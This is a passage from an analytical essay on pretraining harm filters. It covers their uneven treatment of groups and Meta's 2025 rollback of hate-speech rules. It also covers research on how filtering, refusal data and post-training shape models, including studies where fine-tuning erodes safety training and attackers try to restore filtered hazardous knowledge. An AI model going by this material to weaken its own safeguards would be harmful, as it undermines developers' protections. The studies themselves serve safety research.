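| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The same four systems flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But the list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% versus 5.7%), because it contains no slurs specific to transgender people.

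The rates look very high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. This can distort the comparison between groups. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. A word list flags 40 sentences about the first group and 100 about the second, and the other filters flag another 10 about the first and another 100 about the second. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, although it flagged the second group more often. The guard models are less exposed to this problem because their verdicts did not decide which sentences entered the set. Still, a developer cannot learn from the table what share of all writing about transgender people a filter would delete.

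The figures for Central America also need careful reading. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of mentions of the region and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, while the classifier trained on Jigsaw's data flagged 8.1%. A rate so close to 100% from a list of sexual words may mean that most of the sentences came from advertisements or pornography, but Stranisci and colleagues do not break the mentions down by type of page.

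To compare the systems with human judgement, two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They could also describe the harm of keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models had flagged. One such sentence, from a review, described a drag queen character apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. In 16 cases they would have kept a sentence because it gave first-person testimony, which would also be the reason for keeping the memoir.

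Two student interns can't represent the public, and the researchers call the exercise a first pass. The researchers also deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages do not apply to flagged text in general. The students may also have been lenient. They agreed on 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies that each would have kept roughly 83% of the whole sample if they removed about equal numbers. They were therefore about as willing to keep flagged sentences as any others. On this sample, flags were a poor guide to what the students would remove, but that is a weaker finding than that nine in ten flags were wrong.

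The students' reasons also conflicted in a way that more accurate classifiers would not resolve. Advertisements for sex work appear both among the sentences to remove, because they treat women as goods, and among the sentences to keep, because removing them would hide sex workers from view.

### Error, disagreement and policy

A classifier may flag one group's text more often because it misapplies the standard its developer intended. The Hindi insult is a clear case, since nobody who knows the word thinks it is mild. More training examples in Indian English would probably fix the error.

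Better training cannot help when people understand a text equally well but judge it differently. The three native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues agreed well on whether a text sounded like a native speaker's, but no better than chance on whether it reinforced a stereotype. A developer who filters out stereotypes therefore has to decide whose judgement to follow, even within a single community.

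The disparity can also come from a rule that the classifier applies correctly, as when the list of sexual words removes a page of sex education. The developers of guard models differ in what they count as unsafe. On sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, 22.8% of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts were for politically sensitive content, while more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's were for privacy or intellectual property.

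A developer could tell these causes apart by showing the disputed texts to raters from several groups and asking what the written rule requires and whether they themselves consider each text harmful. If the raters agree on what the rule requires and the classifier doesn't follow it, the classifier is wrong. If the classifier follows the rule but all the raters think the text is harmless, the rule is the cause. If the groups disagree about whether the text is harmful, the developer has to settle that disagreement, however well the classifier works.

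Stranisci and colleagues asked only for opinions in their audit, so their results can't show whether the classifier was faulty or the rule was unpopular. The higher rate for transgender mentions may have several causes. Pornographic sites use words for transgender people as labels, and a developer may want to exclude those pages, but the same filter can catch a news report or a memoir. Outsiders could not run the test at all for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues call its disparities "measurable but not explicable" because of gaps in Jigsaw's documentation.

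### One rule for every country

Social media platforms are the closest precedent for applying one standard of harm across the world, and their policies are easier to study because they publish their rules and the dates of changes. Facebook's *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards* (2019) stated that the standards "apply to everyone around the world", while recognising that words affect people differently depending on their community and language. The company, now called Meta, makes some allowance for these differences. It sometimes treats a local expression as a stand-in for a protected group, and users in the European Union can ask it to remove posts that break their own country's law.

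Facebook's rule also makes an exception for users who quote a slur to condemn it or report on it, or who use it about themselves, as long as their intention is clear. Most pretraining filters have no such exception. The memoir would be acceptable on Facebook, though a moderator or classifier could still misread it.

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its "hate speech" rule and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025) recorded the date in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. The change log of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* shows the text before and after.

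| Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Arguing that women should be kept out of military, police or teaching jobs | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Calling transgender people "it", or women household objects | Prohibited | No longer listed |
| Saying that a protected group does not or should not exist | Prohibited | No longer listed |
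| Slurs, Holocaust denial, comparing Black people to apes | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Meta also deleted a sentence from its rationale. According to Fortune (2025), the sentence said that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline.

### The reasons and the criticism

Meta gave two kinds of reason for the changes, one of which was that its systems made too many mistakes. FIRE, an American free-speech group that welcomed the changes, noted Meta's estimate that 10 to 20% of its removals were wrong. Such mistakes are a more direct reason to improve enforcement than to change the rules.

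Meta's other reason was that it considered the rules themselves too restrictive. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described the restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender as "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of policy, arguing that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. In a later statement to the US Senate Commerce Committee, Meta wrote that it wanted to undo the "mission creep" in its rules.

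Zuckerberg was in effect claiming norm drift, that the public's standards had changed while the rule stayed the same. His evidence was largely political. In remarks quoted by The Blaze, he called the recent American elections "a cultural tipping point" towards free speech. Elections are a weak measure of what people find offensive, because people also vote on prices, taxes and other issues. The surveys from Britain and New Zealand found growing objection to discriminatory words in these years, but they don't refute him, because the respondents lived in other countries and were asked about single words.

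Critics objected to the content of Meta's rule change and to its selectiveness. Jenni Olson of the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD told Axios that it was "a complete break with best practices in content moderation". EFF, a digital rights group, first supported the announcement, partly because Meta's automated systems had wrongly removed a good deal of LGBTQ content. After reading the new rule, EFF asked why Meta had used a standard based on what can be said in Congress particularly to allow more speech against LGBTQ people. These positions are consistent, since EFF could want fewer wrongful removals and still object to the new policy.

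Meta cited what Americans could say in their own legislature as a reason for its new hate speech rule, but the rule also applied to users in other countries, such as Kenya and Poland. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) found that the rule would take effect worldwide and immediately, while other parts of the announcement began in the United States.

### A standard that changed in a day

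New Zealanders' objection to a slur for gay men grew by about a point a year, whereas Meta reversed its treatment of an entire kind of statement overnight. For anyone who took Meta's rule as the right label, this was sudden real drift, because the same sentence went from a violation to acceptable. It need not have involved norm drift, since a platform's owner can change its rule even if users' views stay the same.

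Meta wrote its published rule for posts, but suppose a developer had used it as the written instructions for a pretraining filter. In December 2024, the filter would have marked a page calling gay people mentally ill as harmful, and in February 2025 it would have let the same page through. The two corpora would differ on a question that matters a great deal to gay people, though surveys taken in both months would probably have shown no change in opinion to explain it. Any developer who copies a company's standard filters by the version in force on the date they copied it.

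Meta's exception for claims of mental illness was still in force in late November 2026, and the change log listed no revisions after the one that introduced it.

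## What filtering changes in a model, and how hard it is to undo

Meta could change its rule in a day because a platform applies its rule afresh to every post. A pretraining filter changes what a model learns from, so nobody can simply switch off its effects after training. How much this matters depends on premise 2, that removing flagged text changes what a model learns, and premise 4, that developers cannot cheaply update the weights when judgements of harm change. Researchers have tested parts of both premises since 2024, mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones.

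### Missing knowledge, a blurred concept or a borrowed standard

Removing text could affect a model in three ways. The model may lack knowledge, such as what gay teenagers in small towns went through in the 1970s, if the filter removed the memoirs that were almost the only record of it. Its internal representation of the removed kind of text may be blurred, so that it confuses a slur quoted in testimony with one used as an insult. Or it may adopt the filter's standard of harm.

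The worry about value lock-in is mainly that a model will adopt its developer's standard of harm, and neither missing knowledge nor a blurred concept causes that. When a developer deletes a page, the model is trained on neither the page nor its score, so it gets no example of that page labelled "harmful". Similarly, not having read a banned book doesn't make someone approve of the ban. The model learns about the subject from the remaining pages, which can lean towards the developer's standard or against it.

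Suppose 1,000 pages in a corpus use a certain word for gay people, 600 as an insult and 400 to describe the writer. A filter that removes 90% of the insults and half of the self-descriptions leaves 60 insults and 200 self-descriptions, so the share of insults falls from 60% to 23%. A cruder filter meant to reduce abuse might remove frank writing about sex and miss politely worded abuse. If it removes half of the insults and 90% of the self-descriptions, it leaves 300 insults and 40 self-descriptions. The share of insults then rises to 88%, and a model trained on those pages would learn the word mainly as an insult.

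A developer who rewrites flagged pages to include a warning, or turns them into examples of refusal, teaches the model the standard much more directly than one who removes them, because the training text then contains the judgement.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text might make a model easier to correct later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on text from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, the collection whose word list Bender and colleagues had criticised. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of five percentage points from 0 to 25%. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so the total rose from 20.1 billion tokens without 4chan to 25.7 billion with the most 4chan. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

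They expected toxic text to help because a model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. Li and colleagues measure how far a concept *i* overlaps with others by its entanglement:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*

Here *v*ᵢ is a vector of length one in the concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if that direction is perpendicular to every other concept's and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the highest entanglement among them is at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)), which is 0.43 for a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions. When Li and colleagues gave the toy model more examples of a rare concept, its entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the others. If toxicity is rare in a corpus, it may share a direction with something harmless,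 and pushing the model away from one will then push it away from the other too.

Simple classifiers, called probes, were trained to tell from the Olmo models' internal activity whether people had labelled a text toxic. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan data were more accurate than those on the clean model, but only by about one percentage point on average. The clean model therefore represented toxicity slightly less distinctly. The models also became better at recognising toxic statements about minorities as the share of 4chan rose, so the model with the cleanest corpus was the worst at it. This counts against the idea that a model absorbs the standard of the filter that cleaned its corpus.

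Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output, from 0 to 100, on a set of prompts about minority groups.

| Training data | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 28.3 | 19.8 |
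| With 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

The model with 4chan was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but much less toxic with it. Strong steering, however, damaged its general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's. Medium steering of the model with 4chan did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one, so comparing those two is fairer. In that comparison, the model with 4chan was still far less toxic on these prompts (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it was less toxic on both sets.

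Steered toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. With direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, the score on the prompts about minorities fell from 38.9 for the clean model to 27.5 with 10% 4chan and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, no amount of 4chan improved the score by as much as two points.

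These shares are far above the 3.9% of web pages that HarmFormer classed as toxic. Li and colleagues also scored the output with Perspective, so a model could have done well partly by avoiding words that Perspective rates as toxic, including the slur the memoir quotes. 4chan posts are themselves abusive, while the memoir describes abuse from the victim's side. The experiment is a reason for developers not to assume that a cleaner corpus makes a better model, but it does not measure what they lose by removing testimony.

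### Training only on the safest pages

Maini and colleagues found a similar effect on refusals. They gave models with 1.7 billion parameters the same safety post-training, then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems to test whether the safety training would survive an unrelated change. Before the fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Afterwards, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of them, and the one pretrained only on pages with a safety score of 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

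Their filter was much stricter than usual. It kept only pages that scored 0, and because even a passing mention of politics can score 2, it removed a lot of harmless writing. That loss may partly explain the five-point rise, which a filter that removes only the worst few per cent might not cause.

Adding text reduced compliance more than removing text did. Rewritten versions of the pages that had scored 1 to 3 reduced it to 33.6%. Dialogues based on pages that had scored 4 or 5, in which an assistant refuses a request, reduced it to 25.1%, and articles explaining why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20.0%.

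But the model also learns the filter's standard of harm from these additions. One original page showed a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with little more than a caption. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child that lynching is a painful part of history connected to racism. Few people would object to that lesson, but the scoring prompt's example about overthrowing a corrupt government is more contested. Pages like it would become dialogues in which an assistant politely declines to help. If people later came to judge such writing differently, the developer would have to undo what the model learned from those refusals as well as teach it the missing material.

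*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewritten pages and refusals to study timing. Its models, also with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the safety data from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages until the safety data was added, 20% or 60% of the way through training. A fourth trained only on safe pages throughout. Before any post-training, the fourth was the least safe under ordinary sampling, and the models that received the safety data at 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that received it at 20% did best.

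The best timing changed when Sam and colleagues used a search method that steers the model away from text likely to carry a warning tag. With this method, introducing the safety data, including the tags, from the start worked best. Models that were given safety data later also saw less of it, so the comparison doesn't separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, which quantity alone would not explain.

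The model trained only on safe pages also answered fewer trivia questions correctly, 6.0% compared with 12.7% for the model trained with safety data from the start. Sam and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the rewritten text, but some of the answers may have been on pages that the filter removed and the rewriting restored. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Across all seven tests of general ability, the two models were only about a point apart.

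Their probes come closest to testing whether a model adopts the filter's standard. The earlier the safety data arrived in training, the more cleanly a probe could separate safe from harmful pages using the model's internal activity, especially when the harmful pages had carried tags. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, using the scoring prompt that Maini and colleagues had used to sort the pages. Early exposure therefore made the filter's categories easier to find inside the model, but this doesn't show that the model applies them. A direct test would ask filtered and unfiltered models to judge disputed texts and compare their answers with the filter's, which none of these experiments did.

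### Knowledge that later training did not restore

The evidence for lasting effects is much stronger when the removed text contains precise knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents related to a narrow, dangerous area of biology. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew far less about the dangerous subject than the unfiltered model did, but they performed as well on tests of unrelated knowledge.

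O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one such safeguard but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

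O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini and colleagues' project to see whether filtering out harmful text in general also makes a model more resistant to fine-tuning. The filtered models did not consistently resist it better than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a fact which appears in only a few documents is hard to learn without them, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt to help with a harmful request. This hypothesis fits the pattern in all the experiments so far.

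If it is right, a filter with a contested standard can do both kinds of damage to a model when it removes a memoir. A developer can probably restore the memoir's frankness and vocabulary with modest post-training, because these are matters of style. But if the filter removes almost every page recording facts such as which bar the police raided, what the local doctor prescribed, or what people called one another in private, it would leave a gap as durable as the one in biology. A toxicity filter is seldom that thorough, because it flags pages by how they are written and will usually miss some on any subject. The lasting losses should therefore fall mostly on subjects that few people wrote about and that are hard to describe without quoting abuse or discussing sex.

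A developer may be able to reverse filtering even when an attacker can't. The 300 million tokens in the fine-tuning test were about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be an attacker's main obstacle, and cite a cost of over $200,000 for producing the dataset and tests they used. A developer who kept the removed documents already has the data and could continue pretraining on billions of tokens, which the study did not try. If the developer deleted the documents, or released a model without them, other people may have no data with which to restore the knowledge. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they removed. That makes sense for material on biological weapons, but it would be a poor rule for memoirs.

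An easier remedy is also available, which is to put the missing text in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This weakens filtering as a defence against weapons, but it helps here because a user who supplies the memoir can discuss it with a model that never trained on it. The remedy only helps users who already know that the memoir exists.

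### Why a small correction may wear off

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) proposes that post-training might not last because language models have elasticity, a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. One part of elasticity, resistance, means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. The other, rebound, means that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model, the faster it goes back when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction.

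They treat a language model as a way to compress text. If a model gives the next word a probability of *p*, an efficient code can store that word in −log₂ *p* bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training raises the probability the model gives to the training text, so that text compresses to fewer bits.

Now suppose a model of limited size has to compress a huge pretraining corpus *D*₁ and a small alignment dataset *D*₂. It saves the most space by fitting the large corpus well, since a small saving per word adds up over many more words. Ji and colleagues then add a still smaller third dataset, which stands for some later fine-tuning, and ask how much worse the model fits the other two. They derive that the losses are inversely related to size:

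loss of fit on *D*₂ / loss of fit on *D*₁ ∝ |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|

If a model is pretrained on a trillion tokens and aligned on a billion, further fine-tuning makes it lose fit on the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast as on the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further than the stiff one. In their experiments, further fine-tuning eroded alignment quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

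The derivation assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the latest data can have a disproportionate influence for its size. The theory is therefore better at explaining why alignment is fragile than at predicting how much of it a given round of fine-tuning will undo.

Elasticity supports both sides of the argument about filtering. If post-training wears off, developers have a reason to build safety into the corpus. But a developer who later corrects a filter's mistake with a small dataset may also find that the next unrelated fine-tuning undoes the correction. The model would then return to the mix of text in the filtered corpus, which contains few memoirs but doesn't label them harmful or acceptable.

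In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which fine-tuning examples move a model back toward its pretrained behavior. They took 15,000 harmless instructions and measured each example's gradient, which shows how strongly it would change the weights. Then they fine-tuned two aligned models on different selections of 3,000. Attacks on one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, initially succeeded 2.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients raised this to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random selection and only 5.8% for examples with medium-sized gradients. The examples with large gradients also moved the model's output closer to that of the original pretrained version, as the elasticity theory would predict.

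The evidence for the mechanism is modest. Large gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights only slightly more than moderate ones did, and this effect appeared in different parts of the network in the two models. Many of the examples with large gradients called for a very short answer where the aligned model would have written a long one, so a format mismatch may explain some of the damage. Careful choice of later training data prevented most of the loss, which is more encouraging for a developer who wants a correction to last.

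### Models trained only on old text

Historically bounded models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, are an extreme case of data selection. The largest in these studies is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and they warn that it "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on" and can offend users. According to the project's download page (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*), a second model with the same architecture and training compute was trained on the modern web. Differences between the two therefore come from the data.

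*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the twins on questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Some questions asked for a short passage suited to a particular writer, such as an Indian nationalist historian of 1922. Talkie gave the authentic passage the highest probability in 24.9% of cases, and its twin did so in 13.6%. For missing phrases and sentences, the figures were 39.5% and 18.2%. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models trained on modern data did better than the historical ones. Underwood and colleagues point out that surviving texts are a biased sample of past behaviour, so a model of 1930 mainly reflects people who got into print.

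*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), a Polish project, trained models on about 3.1 billion words published from 1800 to 1918 and measured their prejudice directly. The largest, with 349 million parameters, answers questions about later events with the closest match from its training data. For example, it dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and describes a building collapse that killed a crown prince. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a smaller version produced a stock antisemitic figure of the period, the Jewish innkeeper who spreads drunkenness.

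Neutral prompts seldom had this effect. The largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 12.4% of 2,577 continuations. Kocur read 32 of these 320 passages and judged three to be prejudiced, which implies a rate of about 1% of all continuations, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%. Kocur also used five present-day language models to classify 301 such passages by the same written definition of prejudice, and the highest rate of prejudice found was 6.3 times the lowest. A developer who filtered old newspapers with one of these models would therefore get a very different corpus depending on which model they chose.

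These historical models show that selecting data can set much of a model's outlook, but they are an extreme case. An ordinary harm filter has a much smaller effect, and these models can't show how large it is. A date cutoff removes everything written later, including the facts, words and arguments that changed people's minds. A harm filter usually removes a few per cent of the text and leaves writing from every period. A model trained on a filtered modern corpus can still learn that "queer" was an insult, that people reclaimed it and that some still dislike it. A model trained only on text up to 1930 has no record of how standards changed after that. A modern filter would also try to remove the kind of prejudiced text that the historical models learned from.

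The developers' difficulties with post-training are evidence about premise 4. Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers during post-training. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in the numbered lists of modern websites. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took care to avoid such effects in TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Apart from a short list of common function words, every word in their example answers had to come from the historical passage the answer was based on. They did this because modern examples bring in modern language and attitudes even when they mention no modern fact.

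If a little modern post-training is enough to spoil a model of 1913, a little should also do much to update a model with an outdated filter. This weakens premise 4 for manner and style, but it is less clear whether it does so for knowledge or deeper attitudes. Neither project tested whether the modern habits would fade after further training, as elasticity predicts.

### If models are replaced within months

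The strongest reply to the worry about outdated filters is that developers replace their models too often for any one model to become outdated. Reflection AI pretrained Beam in under four weeks. The acceptability of slurs in New Zealand fell by one or two percentage points a year, so public standards would hardly change over the life of a typical model. When they do change, the developer can apply a new standard to the next corpus, and much of the text that earlier filters rejected is still in public archives such as Common Crawl.

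This reply largely works for a company that keeps its weights private and revises its filter for each new model, but it fails for any snapshot that is still in use after the model is retired.

Open weights are the clearest case, because nobody can recall the copies. Bach and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on versions of Llama and Qwen from 2024. Researchers often choose older models because they are well understood, so this is weak evidence of how long the public uses them. But it shows that a release, with any gaps left by filtering, remains available after newer models have surpassed it.

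Filters can stay in use longer than models. Maini and colleagues noted that developers were still using a toxicity classifier from 2019 on a corpus published in 2024. They released their own classifier as a better replacement and hoped that it might become a standard. If it does, many developers will filter by the same 2025 standards of harm, even after they replace their models. Developers could retrain the classifier at little expense, but someone would first have to notice that it is out of date.

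Anyone who downloads a cleaned dataset accepts the filtering choices already made in it. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus dates from 2020 at the latest, and Li and colleagues still used it as their standard of clean text in 2025. They used it in a controlled experiment, where an old and familiar corpus is an advantage. A developer who chose it for a new product would also be training on text filtered with its word list.

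Text written by older models carries past judgements about harm into new models in a less visible form. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to generate the rewritten pages, about 100 billion tokens in all, and Sam and colleagues trained new models on that text in 2026. Anyone who trains a model on it in 2030 will be teaching that model a 2024 model's explanations of why something was harmful. Revising the filter would not change those explanations unless the developer also regenerated the pages. Levine and colleagues observe that modern models are all closely related, because they learned from the web either directly or through the output of other models. A newer model may therefore have learned some of its judgements from the one it replaced.

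## Whether models slow the change of norms among their users

Premise 5 includes the claim that a model with an old standard hinders the change of standards itself. This is true only if models lag behind the public and people adjust their own judgements to match the models' answers. A newer model that learned its judgements from an older one may trail public opinion for years, but that meets only the first condition. Similarly, an encyclopedia from 1990 is out of date, but it slows a change of opinion only if people still consult it and believe it.

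### How far behind current models are

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models' estimates with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions about religion, authority and tolerance for decades. They asked the models how people in each of 40 countries would answer, without naming a year. For the 36 countries where values had measurably changed, they then identified the past survey closest to each model's estimates. For Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, that survey was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 it was 7 years older, with the other two models in between. Adding the latest survey's year to the prompt made almost no difference.

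Part of this lag may come from the method. A model can only be matched to an existing survey, so random error can make it look behind the latest one but never ahead of it. Three of the four models also placed countries further towards tolerance and self-expression than the surveys did. Most of the countries had been moving in that direction, so a user who followed the model on those questions would change sooner. The study does not trace the lag to filtering. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) suggests that post-training may even pull models towards recent opinion, because people living today rate their answers.

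### Assistants that remember old values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of what an outdated assistant could do to its users. *V* stands for a user's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of those values, and *E* for the values that best suit current social conditions. Each is a point in a space with many dimensions, but a single line is enough to show how the model works. At every step:

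change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is how fast the user learns from society, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. The full model adds the influence of friends and random variation.

Suppose *E* moves at a steady speed *v*. After a while *V* and *M* move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The assistant keeps up only if λ(*V* − *M*) = *v*, so *V* − *M* = *v*/λ. The user keeps up only if *w*(*E* − *V*) − α*v*/λ = *v*, which gives:

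*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ)

This matches the result Tomašev and colleagues derive. Without an assistant, the user would trail society by *v*/*w*, and the assistant multiplies that distance by 1 + α/λ. With *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the distance is 0.10 without an assistant, 0.14 with one that learns quickly (λ = 0.5), and 0.50 with one that learns slowly (λ = 0.05).

In all of these cases the user's values lag behind society's but move just as fast. They move more slowly if the assistant stops learning altogether (λ = 0). Tomašev and colleagues do not work out this case for steady drift, but the result follows from their equations. *M* stays where it started, the user's values move at only *vw*/(α + *w*), and the gap between the user and society grows by *v*α/(α + *w*) at every step, without limit. With the same numbers, users move at a third of society's speed and fall behind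 by another 0.0067 per step. This fits the paper's analysis of sudden shocks, in which the time users need to recover grows without bound as λ approaches zero.

Change also slows if *E* depends on the users, as norms about offensive language surely do. Tomašev and colleagues add a term that pulls *E* towards the population's average values at a rate κ, while outside causes keep pushing it at speed *v*. Society then moves at *v* / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)). The table uses κ = 0.1 and the earlier values for the other parameters.

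| | No assistant | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' distance behind *E* | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 | grows by 0.0067 per step |
| Speed of users' values | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
| Speed of society if *E* follows users | 0.005 | 0.0042 | 0.0017 | 0 |

In the last row, a frozen assistant eventually stops change because the users whose norms it holds in place also keep society's norms from changing. Tomašev and colleagues call this feedback "double stagnation". They count any distance from *E* as a loss, although slowing a harmful change would be a benefit.

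### How little of this describes a filter

Tomašev and colleagues model personal assistants that each learn one user's values. A pretraining filter uses no information about individual users, so a fixed pretraining standard is only the limiting case of their model, where λ is zero and the old standard replaces *M*.

One of their extensions comes closer, because it gives every assistant the same fixed set of developer-written values, *C*, alongside what it learns about its user. *M* then settles between the user and *C*, and exerts a weaker but permanent pull on every user towards *C*. They do not combine this with a moving *E*, but the equations allow it. If the assistant weights *C* and the user equally, the effective influence falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the gap grows by 0.005 per step instead of 0.0067. Personalisation therefore reduces the effect of a fixed standard but does not remove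 it.

Even this version probably overstates a filter's effect, because deleting pages does not teach a model the standard directly, and *M* moves with each new model if developers have revised the standard. The extension fits best where developers keep reusing written refusals or explanations of harm as training text.

### A loop between a model and all its users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a model that keeps learning from all its users. In their mathematical version, one AI and *N* − 1 people estimate the same unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements of it. At every step the AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own opinions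 twice.

Let *a* be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each time confidence passes from the people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (*N* − 1)*ab*. If that product is greater than 1, this confidence grows with every round and soon outweighs new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate. The group then becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer. This happens if *a* and *b* both exceed 0.1 in a group of 100 people, or 0.001 in a group of a million, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

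This result seems to conflict with the previous one, because Tomašev and colleagues treat an assistant that learns quickly from its user as the remedy, while Qiu and colleagues find that learning more from users brings lock-in closer. The results differ because a personal assistant follows one person who can see society directly, whereas a shared model gives users a blend of everyone's views as if it were new information. A frozen model has *a* = 0, so it cannot form this feedback loop. For pretraining, the loop matters only across generations of models, when developers train each model on text by people whom the previous model influenced. The mathematics also assumes that there is a true answer, and there may be none to how offensive a word is.

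Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, hold opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy summarised all the opinions and presented itself as an expert. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range. But people might well behave differently, because the agents were copies of one model, were told to trust the expert, and received no new evidence.

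Their real-world data came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations on a site that offered access to ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. In all three cases they could test, the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of either model.

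The results were weaker when the study followed individual heavy users. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as partial support. Even a firm result would show only that people wrote to a chatbot about a narrower range of things, which they might do because they had learned what it was good at, even while their moral judgements kept changing.

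### How far chatbots move people's judgements

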